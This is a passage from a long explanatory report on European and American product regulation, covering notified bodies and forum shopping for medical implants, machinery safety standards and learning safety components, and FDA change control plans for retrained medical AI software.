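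The day after the broadcast, the Dutch health minister told parliament that the programme had clearly shown the system failing, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*. She complained that a manufacturer could bring a device to market with a study of the literature, whereas the Netherlands wanted a clinical study. An opposition member asked her to add a Dutch test for devices already approved elsewhere in Europe. The minister replied that such a test would not hold up under EU law. A country must normally admit products certified by another country's notified body, even if it distrusts that body.

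### Why leniency can attract customers

A manufacturer can choose a notified body anywhere in Europe, and one certificate lets it sell across the whole European market. The body hopes to keep the manufacturer as a paying client through years of audits and renewals. If it demands an extra study, it risks losing the client to a competitor. Patients bear most of the harm from a bad decision but have no say in which body makes it.

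A manufacturer needs only one certificate, so a few lenient bodies can matter a great deal. Suppose that 4 of 80 bodies would pass a dangerous implant. A manufacturer that picks one at random has a 5% chance of getting a lenient one. If it talks to 14 before choosing one, the chance that at least one is lenient rises to about 54%. With an agent who knows which bodies are lenient, it doesn't need to search at all. The average quality of notified bodies is therefore a poor measure of how well the system keeps out a determined manufacturer.

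A committee of British members of parliament examined the problem in 2012. Its chair said they were shocked that manufacturers shopped around for the least stringent regime, according to UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants*. IMechE, the British engineers' institution, reported in its summary that some companies rejected by one body obtained approval from another. The committee suggested that notified bodies consider publishing every approach from a manufacturer, whether or not it led to a complete application. This would have covered conversations like those about the Changi hip, most of which never became applications.

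Notified bodies also have reasons to be strict. A body can lose its designation, and the PIP judgments exposed TÜV Rheinland to claims from thousands of women. Large manufacturers may value a certificate from a respected body, since hospitals and foreign regulators look at it too. These pressures probably keep many bodies careful, but they are weaker for a small body with little reputation to lose, and weaker still when the harm from an implant takes years to appear.

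Undercover reporting cannot separate the effect of the payment from other possible causes of an assessor's carelessness, such as lack of expertise. The theory suggests breaking the link between the manufacturer's choice and the assessor's income. When the European Commission consulted on reforming the medical device rules in 2008, a few of the 200 respondents proposed paying notified bodies from a fund financed by industry, according to the Commission's *Impact assessment on the revision of the regulatory framework for medical devices* (2012). Europe did not adopt the idea, but researchers in India soon tested something very similar.

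### A field experiment in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays a private auditor, who measures its emissions and reports them to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with that regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 factories, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They left about half of the factories under the usual system and changed the rules for the rest.

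For the second group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then returned to a random sample of the factories and repeated the measurements. The auditors knew about these re-checks in advance. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from the rules and not just from selecting better auditors.

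Factories with the reformed audits also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Better information changed behaviour because the regulator could punish serious violations, even by closing a factory. Gujarat later adopted random assignment as part of its audit system.

The experiment is strong evidence that payment by the audited company can corrupt an assessment, and that a reform can undo much of the damage. The factories received random assignment of auditors, central payment and re-checks together, so the experiment does not show which of these caused the improvement. A government that adopted only one of them could not count on the same result.

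A Gujarati auditor and a notified body differ in three important ways. A second engineer can repeat an emission measurement, but whether the evidence for a hip implant is good enough is a judgement on which two competent reviewers may disagree. Second opinions would still reveal a body that was consistently more lenient than its peers, but they would cost more than repeating a measurement.

Expertise also limits random assignment. Most qualified auditors could measure the output of most factories, but only some notified bodies have specialists in pacemakers or heart valves. A lottery among three suitable bodies is possible but leaves little to chance, and forcing a manufacturer to switch would waste what a body had learned about a complex device over several years. The third difference is that a notified body makes the certification decision itself, whereas Gujarat has one regulator that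 received the reports and acted on them. The notified body's supervisor may also be in a different country from both the manufacturer and the patients.

Central payment and re-checks transfer more easily than random assignment. A fund could pay whichever body has the right expertise, and a public authority could re-examine a small random sample of files without delaying any certificate. European legislators adopted a version of the re-checks but still let manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies.

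### Checking the checkers

After PIP, the Commission brought foreign experts into the supervision of notified bodies under a Joint Action Plan of 2012. A national authority working alone might lack specialists or hesitate to close a local company. By early 2015, ten bodies had lost their designation and two had stopped working on active implants, such as pacemakers, according to the Dutch Ministry of Health's *Hulpmiddelenbeleid in de gezondheidszorg* (2015). If there were originally 78 bodies, as Godlee counted, about one in eight had lost its designation. The ministry did not say how many of the ten had been lenient rather than failing on other grounds, such as staffing.

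The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 went further and ended every existing designation. A body that wanted to continue had to reapply and show that it had enough specialists of its own, including clinical ones. A team of experts, normally one from the Commission and two from other member states, examines each application with the national authority and visits the applicant's offices.

National authorities must also review a sample of their notified bodies' assessments, with particular attention to clinical evidence. These reviews are the European counterpart of the re-checks in Gujarat. But the authority usually starts from the notified body's report, so it may be less likely to find what the body overlooked than a reviewer who starts from the manufacturer's file.

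The regulation also bars manufacturers from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. The old directive already required manufacturers to declare that they had not done this. Under the regulation, a manufacturer must also tell a new body about any earlier application that it withdrew or that another body refused, and notified bodies must tell one another when a manufacturer withdraws. These rules make it harder for a manufacturer to withdraw just before a refusal and start again elsewhere with a clean record.

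These rules apply only from the formal application, so a manufacturer can still ask 14 bodies for a quotation, describe its product and hear how each one reacts. A second body may also approve a product that the first refused, provided that it has considered the refusal. This is reasonable, because the first body may have been wrong, but it means that the ban limits shopping around without ending it. The British committee's proposal to publish all approaches would go further, but it would also reveal unfinished products to competitors, which may be why manufacturers would resist it.

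### Fewer bodies and a queue of old certificates

Redesignation was slow. The first body received its new designation in January 2019, about 20 months after the regulation entered into force. When the regulation began to apply in May 2021, 20 bodies had qualified, roughly a quarter of the number that existed in 2012. The number rose to 36 by the end of 2022 and about 50 by 2025.

Meanwhile, the work per certificate had increased. The regulation requires more clinical evidence and moves some products, including much medical software, into higher risk classes that need a notified body. Manufacturers also had to replace the certificates for products they already sold. The Commission reported in January 2023 that 22,793 certificates under the old directives were due to expire by May 2024, about 17,000 of them in the last five months. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications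 under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. They expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024.

A new certificate typically took 13 to 18 months, and fees rose with the hours specialists spent on each file. This was hardest on small manufacturers and on products for rare conditions, whose sales may never cover the cost of a new assessment. Some companies withdrew such devices. Counts of discontinued products do not show whether patients were better off, because a withdrawal can be good for them if the evidence for the device was poor but harms them if the device worked and nothing can replace it.

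Legislators postponed the deadlines instead of letting thousands of certificates lapse. In April 2020, during the pandemic, they moved the start of the regulation from May 2020 to May 2021. In March 2023 they extended the old certificates again, until the end of 2027 for most high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the others. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by September 2024. Legislators granted similar extensions for laboratory tests.

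The extensions kept products in hospitals, but they also let implants approved under the rules in force at the time of the fake hip and the fruit net stay on sale for more than ten years after the PIP scandal. Under the extensions, a device keeps its old certificate only as long as its maker does not significantly change its design or intended purpose. In their guidance, the national authorities treat correcting a software error as a minor change but changing an algorithm as a significant one. A company could therefore go on selling a device with an outdated algorithm, while an improved version had to join the queue for a full assessment. Having assessors approve plans for certain changes in advance would shorten that queue, but the plans would also need to be assessed.

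### Rigour and capacity

Besides limiting unannounced audits, the Commission's December 2025 proposal would change three routine duties:

| Duty | Current rule | Direction of the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Audit at least once a year | Lighter routine surveillance |
| Technical files of medium-risk devices | Notified body reviews a representative sample | Less sampling |
| Certificates | Expire after at most five years, then recertification | Periodic review in place of full renewal |

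The last change is the easiest to defend. Recertification applies to good and bad products alike, on a date unrelated to any sign of trouble, and much of the work repeats an earlier review. If the notified body has monitored the product properly in the meantime, a full renewal adds little. But a certificate without an expiry date is safe only if someone checks the product regularly, and the same proposal would reduce that surveillance. If all three duties are reduced together, a change that one check misses is less likely to be caught by another.

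File sampling deserves more protection than the other duties because it is one of the few checks on the assessors' own earlier judgement. A manufacturer with forty similar devices may have had only a handful of its files examined before sale. Later samples gradually cover the rest, and they give a new reviewer a chance to ask why a colleague accepted a weak claim of equivalence.

In 2026 the European Union added rules on notified bodies' fees and timelines. Notified bodies already had to publish their standard fees, but manufacturers had complained that they couldn't predict how much an assessment would cost or how long it would take. That uncertainty makes it hard for a small company to borrow money or plan a launch. Clearer fees and time limits help manufacturers compare bodies, and they make it harder for a body with a long queue to charge whatever it likes.

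The bodies in the 2012 investigation were also selling faster and cheaper assessments. A body can meet a deadline by hiring people, declining new work or asking fewer questions, and outsiders can see the date of a decision more easily than the quality of the review. Time limits are therefore safest when authorities also re-examine some finished assessments, because otherwise the limits reward bodies for finishing quickly even when they have overlooked problems.

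Manufacturers often argue that Europe must choose between rigour and capacity. In the short run they are partly right, because specialists are scarce, a deeper review takes more of their time, and a notified body that fails redesignation stops issuing certificates. The Commission accepted the trade-off in December 2022, when it allowed longer intervals between complete reassessments of notified bodies, which freed inspectors to examine new applicants.

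But much of the shortage had other causes. Legislators made nearly all certificates expire around the same time and gave the joint teams too little capacity to designate bodies quickly. Many manufacturers applied late or with incomplete files. The pandemic stopped site visits, and Britain's departure from the EU forced several large bodies to move their medical work to offices on the continent. With staggered expiry dates and more inspectors at the start, the queue would have been shorter under the same standard of review. The shortage after 2021 is therefore poor evidence that careful assessment must be slow.

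A shortage of notified bodies can also make them less lenient. A notified body with an 18-month queue does not need to please a difficult customer, since another is waiting. As more bodies qualify and the backlog shrinks, manufacturers regain their bargaining power, and with it the incentive for leniency returns. The Commission's proposal would then reduce routine checks just as competition between notified bodies increases. The Gujarat experiment suggests a cheaper safeguard than keeping every check for every product. Each year, authorities could draw a random sample of certificates, have independent experts repeat the assessments from the manufacturers' files, and publish each notified body's error rate.

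## Machinery standards and safety functions that learn

European machinery law relies much less on notified bodies than medical device law does. The Machinery Directive of 2006 covers products from lawnmowers to automated production lines, and manufacturers assess most of them themselves. Harmonised standards provide much of the assurance that a notified body provides for an implant. A new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. It keeps this approach for ordinary machines but requires a notified body to assess safety components that learn.

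### Standards in place of assessors

Every machine must meet the directive's essential requirements, but stricter assessment rules apply to 23 listed categories, including chainsaws, presses and vehicle lifts. The maker of an unlisted machine uses internal control. Much as with toys, the maker of a listed machine can avoid a notified body only by fully applying harmonised standards that cover all the requirements.

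In a survey for the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Machinery Directive* (2018), companies reported how they had assessed their products over five years. Their answers suggest that about 80% of assessments were internal control of unlisted machines and 10% were internal control of listed ones. Notified bodies took part in the other 10%, so makers of listed machines did without them about half the time. Some companies hired a notified body to reassure customers even when they didn't have to.

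About 800 harmonised standards, divided into three types, supported the directive by then. Type A standards set out design principles for all machines. Each type B standard covers one safety aspect or one kind of safeguard, such as emergency stops, and each type C standard covers one category of machine. A manufacturer usually needs several standards, at €50 to €200 each, which is a noticeable cost for a small firm.

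### A metal press, step by step

The directive lists presses that shape sheet metal between two tools and are loaded by hand, if the tools can travel more than 6 mm and move faster than 30 mm per second. With a shorter travel, a finger hardly fits into the gap, and at a lower speed, the worker has more time to pull back.

The maker starts with a risk assessment under EN ISO 12100, a type A standard. The maker first defines the limits of the machine, including foreseeable misuse such as reaching in to straighten a crooked sheet, then identifies the hazards and estimates the risk. The worst hazard here is that the tools could crush a worker's hand. The injury would be permanent, the worker's hands go near the tools hundreds of times per shift, and the tools close too fast to dodge. The risk is too high, so the maker has to reduce it.

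The law requires the maker to first try to design the hazard out, for example by enclosing the tools. If the work makes that impossible, the maker must add protection, and it may rely on warnings only for the risk that remains. For this press, the maker chooses a light curtain, a row of light beams in front of the tools that stops the press when a hand interrupts a beam.

The curtain must stand far enough away for the press to stop before the hand arrives. In its basic form, the formula in EN ISO 13855, a type B standard, is:

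S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance, K the speed of an approaching hand, T the total stopping time of the curtain and press, and C an allowance for how far a hand can get through before the curtain detects it. For distances up to 500 mm, the standard sets K at 2,000 mm per second. If T is 0.15 seconds and the beams are close enough together to detect a finger, C is zero and the curtain must stand 300 mm away. If the brake wears and T rises to 0.2 seconds, the required distance becomes 400 mm, and a curtain at 300 mm is too close to protect the worker.

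The maker must also use EN ISO 13849-1 to show that the stop function is reliable. The standard's strictest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. At that level, a press that runs 4,000 hours a year for 20 years would have less than a 1% chance of the function failing dangerously. To show that a stop function meets this level, engineers use failure data for the valves, relays and sensors, check how many dangerous faults the system detects by itself, and confirm that no single fault disables the stop.

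Finally, the maker checks the press against the type C standard for presses, EN ISO 16092. If the maker has applied that standard in full and the standard covers every relevant requirement, the maker signs the declaration and sells the press without outside assessment.

### When the standard is wrong

A weak clause in a standard affects every manufacturer that follows it, whereas a lenient notified body affects only its own customers. Member states can raise a formal objection to such a clause. The Commission then consults a committee and decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation.

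Germany used this procedure against EN 474-1, the general safety standard for excavators, loaders and other earth-moving machines. It argued that the clause on the driver's view was inadequate because a machine could pass even if the driver couldn't see people close to it. In January 2015 the Commission cited the standard with a restriction. Passing the visibility test in that clause, taken from the international standard ISO 5006, no longer gave manufacturers a presumption of conformity on this point, so they had to show in another way that drivers could see enough.

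The objection corrected the law and kept the rest of a useful standard. But the procedure works only if a government notices the problem and can prove it, and it does nothing for machines already on building sites. Better-balanced committees might catch such flaws earlier. Respondents to the European Commission's survey said that a few large multinationals often dominated the drafting, while users and authorities had too little say.

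### Thin enforcement and missing accident data

Because so many manufacturers declare conformity themselves, the system needs inspectors to check the results. In 19 countries, authorities carried out about 7,200 machinery inspections a year between 2010 and 2013, or 13 per 100 manufacturers. Sweden carried out 1,904 a year, while Italy, which has one of Europe's three largest machinery industries, carried out 103. About three-quarters of the companies surveyed had gone five years without a machinery inspection.

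When a member state restricts a CE-marked machine as unsafe, it must notify the Commission, which decides whether the measure was justified. The Commission received 45 notifications from 2010 to 2016, a small number for a market worth hundreds of billions of euros. It decided 18 cases and agreed with the member state every time. Three manufacturers went to court. The General Court rejected one challenge, concerning a multi-purpose loader that Denmark had prohibited because it lacked a structure to protect the driver from falling objects. In another case, the court annulled the Commission's decision for reasons unrelated to safety.

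Outside assessment did not clearly make machines safer. In a joint action, authorities from 13 countries examined chainsaws and vehicle lifts, both listed categories. They found significantly more technical faults in products that a notified body had examined than in self-assessed ones, and every product without technical faults was self-assessed. The difference may arise because makers who follow a proven standard in full can skip the notified body, which leaves the bodies with more of the unusual or poorly prepared designs. Still, a type-examination certificate did not guarantee that a product was free of technical faults, even for mature products with detailed standards.

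Accident figures do not show how well the directive worked. In manufacturing, construction and agriculture together, 1,863 people died in accidents at work in 2013. After adjustment for employment, fatal accidents had fallen by 29% since 2008 and non-fatal ones by 28%. The databases do not record which machine was involved or whether it was faulty. The European Commission accepts that it cannot establish a clear link between the directive and the fall, yet it compares the directive's estimated costs of €136 million with the savings from fewer accidents, about €401 million a year. Those savings may include the effects of training, better health care or changes in working methods.

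The evidence is better for trade. Machinery worth €683 billion crossed borders within the EU in 2015, and only 9% of respondents reported that another member state had refused to recognise their product's approval in the previous five years. Most respondents also thought the standards were clear and kept up with technology, although they rated the supply of standards for new products as poor. Manufacturers were the largest group of respondents and tend to favour existing rules, but the low rate of reported refusals is a fairly concrete sign of success.

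### What changes in January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) divides the listed products into two groups, Part A and Part B. Makers of Part B products may use internal control if they fully apply suitable standards, but a notified body must always take part in assessing Part A products.

| Product | Under the 2006 directive | From 20 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Most machines | Internal control | Internal control |
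| Hand-loaded metal press | Internal control if standards fully applied | Internal control if standards fully applied |
| Vehicle lift | Internal control if standards fully applied | Notified body |
| Safety component with self-evolving behaviour | Depended on its function | Notified body |

Part A covers safety components that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also covers machines with such systems built in, but the notified body assesses only the learning system. The Commission can place a category in Part A if it is seriously dangerous and, for example, lacks standards or involves risks that existing methods cannot assess with confidence. Both reasons apply to machine learning, but the compulsory assessment will work only if notified bodies can judge what the standards do not yet cover.

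The internal control option in Part B may also be less available at first than it looks. According to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), makers can use it only if updated or supplementary standards cover all the relevant requirements, and in April 2026 the Commission had yet to adopt its first decision citing standards under the Regulation. The Regulation adds requirements, such as protecting safety software against tampering, that older standards may not cover. A press maker that has declared conformity itself for years might therefore need a notified body. In June 2026 negotiators agreed on a wider fallback that would let the Commission write common specifications where standards are missing or insufficient, according to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026).

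The Regulation also sets requirements for the control systems of evolving machines:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Its maker must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- The system must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, which the Regulation requires to be kept for one year.
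- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

For safety software in general, the control system must also be able to keep a five-year log of versions uploaded after sale, so an inspector can find out which version was running when an accident happened. The maker's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution. The recitals extend this to foreseen software updates.

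### What counts as self-evolving

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning in use, or could also include systems that their makers train before sale and then freeze. Most machine learning products in use today are frozen in this way.

The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words, because a frozen network does not evolve by itself. But it would leave Part A covering very little, since few makers would let a safety function keep learning under rules that forbid hazardous changes. The wide reading fits the purpose better, because frozen networks too are hard to assess before sale, and their behaviour comes from training and cannot be read like ordinary program code.

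The choice between the two readings matters less for one important product, devices that detect people, because these are in Part B whatever technology they use. If no harmonised standard fully covers a learned detector, its maker needs a notified body under either reading. The readings would lead to different requirements once such a standard existed. They already do for learned safety functions that appear nowhere else on the list, which makers could assess without a notified body under the narrow reading.

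The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) lists a recommendation sheet for notified bodies on these two Part A categories. Such sheets align practice among assessors but do not bind courts. The Commission planned to publish its own guide to the Regulation in the last quarter of 2026, according to IBF Solutions, which sells machine safety software.

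### Failures in which nothing breaks

Suppose the press maker replaces the light curtain with a camera and a neural network that recognises hands. A light curtain stops the press for anything that crosses its beams, while the network can tell a hand from a sheet of metal and stop the press only for the hand. But the network may miss a hand in a grey glove against a grey tool, even when every component works as its maker intended.

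The reliability calculation for the light curtain mostly concerns parts that break. Engineers know how a relay or valve can fail, and they design tests to detect the failure. But the camera's network can miss a glove when no part is broken. Adding a second camera with the same network helps little, because both will probably miss the same glove. A second sensor that works on a different principle, such as radar, would help more.

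Safety standards treat errors in ordinary software as design faults. They require a written specification, code reviews, and tests for each requirement. When software learns to recognize hands in images, nobody can specify in pixels what a hand looks like, so the training images largely take the place of the specification. An assessor then has to judge whether those images include enough gloves, skin tones, sleeves and lighting conditions, and the older standards give little help with that.

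Testing alone needs a very large number of examples. Suppose a hand is in the way once an hour when the tools start to close. To meet the limit of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the network must miss fewer than one hand in 10 million. To show this with 95% confidence, the maker needs about 30 million independent, representative tests without a miss. Collecting that many real events on one press would take more than 3,400 years. Staged or simulated images are quicker, but the maker must show that they resemble what happens in real factories. After retraining, the maker can't assume that the old results still hold.

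Standards writers have begun to address this. IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety, advises against using AI to correct faults above the lowest of its four safety levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technology by how far existing safety standards can be applied to it, and states that no known set of methods is enough for some of it. These documents help an assessor structure a decision but give no pass mark like the light curtain's 300 mm.

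The most practical solution today is to keep learning out of the safety function. A robot arm can learn better ways to pick up parts while a separate, conventional controller limits its speed and stops it at a fixed boundary. Assessors can check that controller with familiar methods, however often the learned part changes. This works well in a factory cell but less well for a machine that moves among people on a building site, where a fixed boundary would make the machine useless and recognising people is itself the safety function.

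### When a modified machine needs a new assessment

The directive did not define substantial modification, so authorities relied on guidance. The Regulation defines it as a physical or digital change, made after sale, that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong. As under the Blue Guide, whoever makes the change takes on the manufacturer's duties, but the Regulation exempts private individuals who modify a machine for their own use.

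The definition sets a higher threshold than the Blue Guide's test, under which an unforeseen increase in risk can be enough. This higher threshold makes sense for mechanical changes. If a factory fits a stronger motor to a press and now needs a new guard connected to the controls, someone should reassess the press, but a full assessment would add little if the existing protection still suffices.

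The definition fits learned software less well. An unplanned update might make the hand detector worse at recognising gloves. This raises the risk, but the obvious remedy is to retrain the network or restore the old version. If the press needs no new guard or protective device, the update may not be a substantial modification, even though it weakened the main protection. The maker would still have to correct a machine that no longer complied, and a maker with a type-examination certificate must also tell its notified body about changes that may affect the approved type. But the duty to correct applies once someone has noticed the problem, whereas a new assessment is supposed to find it first.

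The definition also excludes planned updates, and the Regulation doesn't state how specific the plan must be. This gives machine makers the same incentive CERRE sees for AI providers, which is to describe future changes broadly.

### Moving machinery within the AI Act

The original AI Act listed machinery law in Section A of its Annex I. For products covered by the laws in Section A, the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems apply directly, alongside the product law. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery law to Section B, where only a few provisions of the Act apply directly and the other requirements apply through the product law.

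The Commission must now write delegated acts that add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These acts must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, records, human oversight, accuracy, security, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules for AI in products begin to apply. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers that follow the AI Act's standards, which are themselves late, gain a presumption of conformity with the new machinery requirements.

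Legislators gave two main reasons: the specific nature of machinery and the overlap between the laws. Both laws require risk assessment, protection against tampering and records of what the system did. However, the AI Act requires makers to keep logs for at least six months, while the Machinery Regulation requires them to keep data on safety decisions for a year. A manufacturer with one set of requirements and one technical file can spend less time on compliance and more on the machine.

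One objection to the transfer is that it replaces existing rules with a promise to write new ones. If the delegated acts are late, makers of learning safety components will have only the Machinery Regulation to follow, which has no detailed rules on training data. Under Section A, the AI Act's requirements would have applied on the set date without further legislation. Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated act but cannot amend it, so they also have less influence over the details than they had over the AI Act.

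The transfer may also narrow the protection. The AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, while the delegated acts add "health and safety requirements". A detector that recognises workers with darker skin less reliably is a safety problem, and the new rules can cover it. A system that also records how each worker moves raises privacy concerns that fit less easily into machinery law, although data protection law still applies. Companies that sell one AI component to several industries could also face different rules for each use. A camera that detects people could come under the new machinery rules when it guards a press and under the AI Act directly when it controls a lift door, because lifts remain in Section A. If other industries obtain the same treatment, which is already in dispute for medical devices, there will be more of these differences.

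For adaptive AI systems, the most important omission from the provisions that the delegated acts must reflect is the AI Act's rule on when a modified system needs a new assessment. The machinery definition, which emphasises guards and mechanical strength, will probably apply instead. The Commission can reduce this problem because the delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's quality management rules, which require procedures for managing modifications. It could require makers to repeat defined safety tests before each update of a learned safety function and send the results to their notified body, even when the press needs no new guard.

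## Approving future changes to medical software in advance

Regulators can also approve the limits and tests for later updates before a product goes on sale. American medical device law already allows this, and the European Commission proposed it in December 2025. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests that each must pass. If an update stays within the plan, the manufacturer can release it without another review.

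### Locked software in a changing hospital

Makers of medical AI also usually freeze it before sale. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, calls such software "locked". Locked software normally gives the same answer to the same image, so repeating the tests done before sale would give the same results. But if a hospital buys a new scanner or starts seeing older patients, a program trained on the old kind of images may make more mistakes even though its code hasn't changed.

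Such a decline is hard to notice. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after sale, points out that the adverse event database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not record it, because gradual degradation is not a reportable event. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning.

Retraining on recent images may solve the problem, but it also changes the device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* says that the FDA generally requires a further submission when a device needs changes after sale. This is a supplement to the original approval for the riskiest devices and, for most others, a new 510(k), in which the maker argues that its device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. A company that retrained its software every quarter might need four reviews a year, so it has a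 reason to release improvements rarely or not at all.

### The American law

The FDA proposed change plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress wrote them into law in December 2022, so a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared, as long as the device keeps its intended use. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes and require the manufacturer to notify the agency or users if the device stops working as intended under the plan.

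The statute covers all kinds of devices. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details for AI. FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025 and kept the same three-part plan.

The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a company departs from its plan, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded under the law, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the FDA and the company cannot agree on the plan, the company can withdraw it and still get the device authorised.

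### The three parts of a plan

The first part describes the planned changes. FDA recommends listing a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same type, accepting images from other makes of scanner, and improving results for a patient group that the authorised use already covered but for which data were scarce. The maker must also explain how often it expects to update the device and whether every hospital will receive the same version.

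The FDA will consider plans that let software update itself. It regards these plans as more complex and suggests that makers set boundaries for automatic updates.

The second part is the protocol for making and testing the changes, and it has four components:

- **Data:** where new images come from, who decides the correct answer for each, and how the developer keeps test images out of training.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
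- **Evaluation:** the measures, statistical tests and pass marks, all fixed in advance.
- **Release:** how the maker installs the update, informs users, monitors results and, if necessary, returns to the old version.

If a new version fails and the maker cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it must record the failure and not release the version. A maker can still weaken the tests by trying many versions. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of passing a version that is not good enough. If the maker tests ten such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reusing the same test images is also a problem, because developers learn from each result which images their software gets wrong. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

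The third part assesses the effects of the changes. The maker compares the unmodified device to a version with each change made separately, weighs benefits against risks, and explains how the changes affect one another and what they do together. Two changes that are harmless separately may cause harm together. For example, software might work well with a cheaper camera and with patients who have cataracts, but fail when the cheaper camera photographs an eye with a cataract.

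### An image classifier retrained every quarter

Suppose a company sells software that examines photographs of the retina and refers patients with signs of diabetic eye disease to a specialist. In tests before sale, it caught 92% of diseased eyes (its sensitivity) and cleared 88% of healthy ones (its specificity). The plan lets the company retrain the software every quarter on new photographs from the same kinds of camera. Three eye specialists must grade each test photograph.

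| Test | Limit in the plan | Original | April version | July version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | At least 90% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Specificity | At least 85% | 88% | 88% | 89% |
| Largest loss of sensitivity in any patient group, compared with the original | At most 2 points | – | 1 point | 5 points, in patients over 75 |
| Result | | Authorised | Released | Not released |

The April version is within the plan, so the company releases it, updates the instructions, tells users and keeps the test records. The July version is better on average but misses more disease in patients over 75. It fails only because the plan limits how much performance can drop in each group.

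In October the company trains the software to find glaucoma in the same photographs. The new version passes every test in the table and detects glaucoma well, but it is outside the plan, which does not mention glaucoma, so the company needs a new submission. FDA gives a similar hypothetical example, in which software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays is trained to detect collapsed lungs.

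A planned change also falls outside the plan if the company does not follow the protocol. If only one specialist grades the photographs, the company cannot use the plan to release that version, however good the results look.

The limit for patient groups is the hardest to test. Suppose the original and the new version disagree on 6% of the diseased eyes in a group, and each is right equally often when they disagree. To show with 95% confidence that the new version is no more than two points worse, the company needs about 580 diseased eyes from that group. It may not find that many from a small minority in one quarter. It could pool data from several quarters or accept less certainty, but it should specify which in the plan, before anyone has seen the results.

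### How small losses add up

A plan usually has to allow small losses in performance, because test results vary by chance. If it required every version to score at least as well as the last, it would reject about half of the versions that were exactly as good. But if each version is compared only with the one before it, these losses can add up.

Suppose a classifier starts with an accuracy of 95%, and each version may be one point worse than the version before it:

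| Version | Accuracy | Loss from previous version | Loss from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 94% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Update 2 | 93% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Update 3 | 92% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Update 4 | 91% | 1 point | 4 points |
| Update 5 | 90% | 1 point | 5 points |

Every update passes, but after 15 months of quarterly releases the device makes twice as many errors as the one the regulator reviewed. If the plan instead applies the one-point limit to the original device rather than the previous version, update 2 fails, and the total loss cannot exceed one point. Statisticians call this problem "biocreep" in drug trials, where a series of new drugs, each slightly worse than the last, can drift towards being no better than a placebo.

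FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the current one. A comparison with the original alone would show only a one-point drop if software that had improved from 95% to 98% fell to 94% in one update.

To compare versions fairly, the company must keep a working copy of the original and run it on the new test images, because a score from 2024 is a poor guide to performance on harder images from 2026. Even then, if the original's sensitivity has fallen to 88% on images from newer cameras, a new version with 87.5% would pass. A fixed minimum, like the 90% sensitivity in the retina example, prevents this.

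*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update made under a plan to Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and the test set. For subgroups of patients, the protocol instead required a comparison with the prior version. In a first update the prior version is the original, so the two rules are equivalent. If the company applied the subgroup rule over repeated updates, results for one group could decline while the overall figures stayed above their targets.

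Losses can also build up from one company's product to the next, because a company filing a 510(k) compares its new device with one already on the market. The 2022 statute limits this by requiring a comparison with the older device as it was before any changes under its plan. But if the FDA later clears the updated device in a new submission, other companies can use that version for comparison.

### Few plans and thin public records

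Few manufacturers have used the option so far. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had such a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

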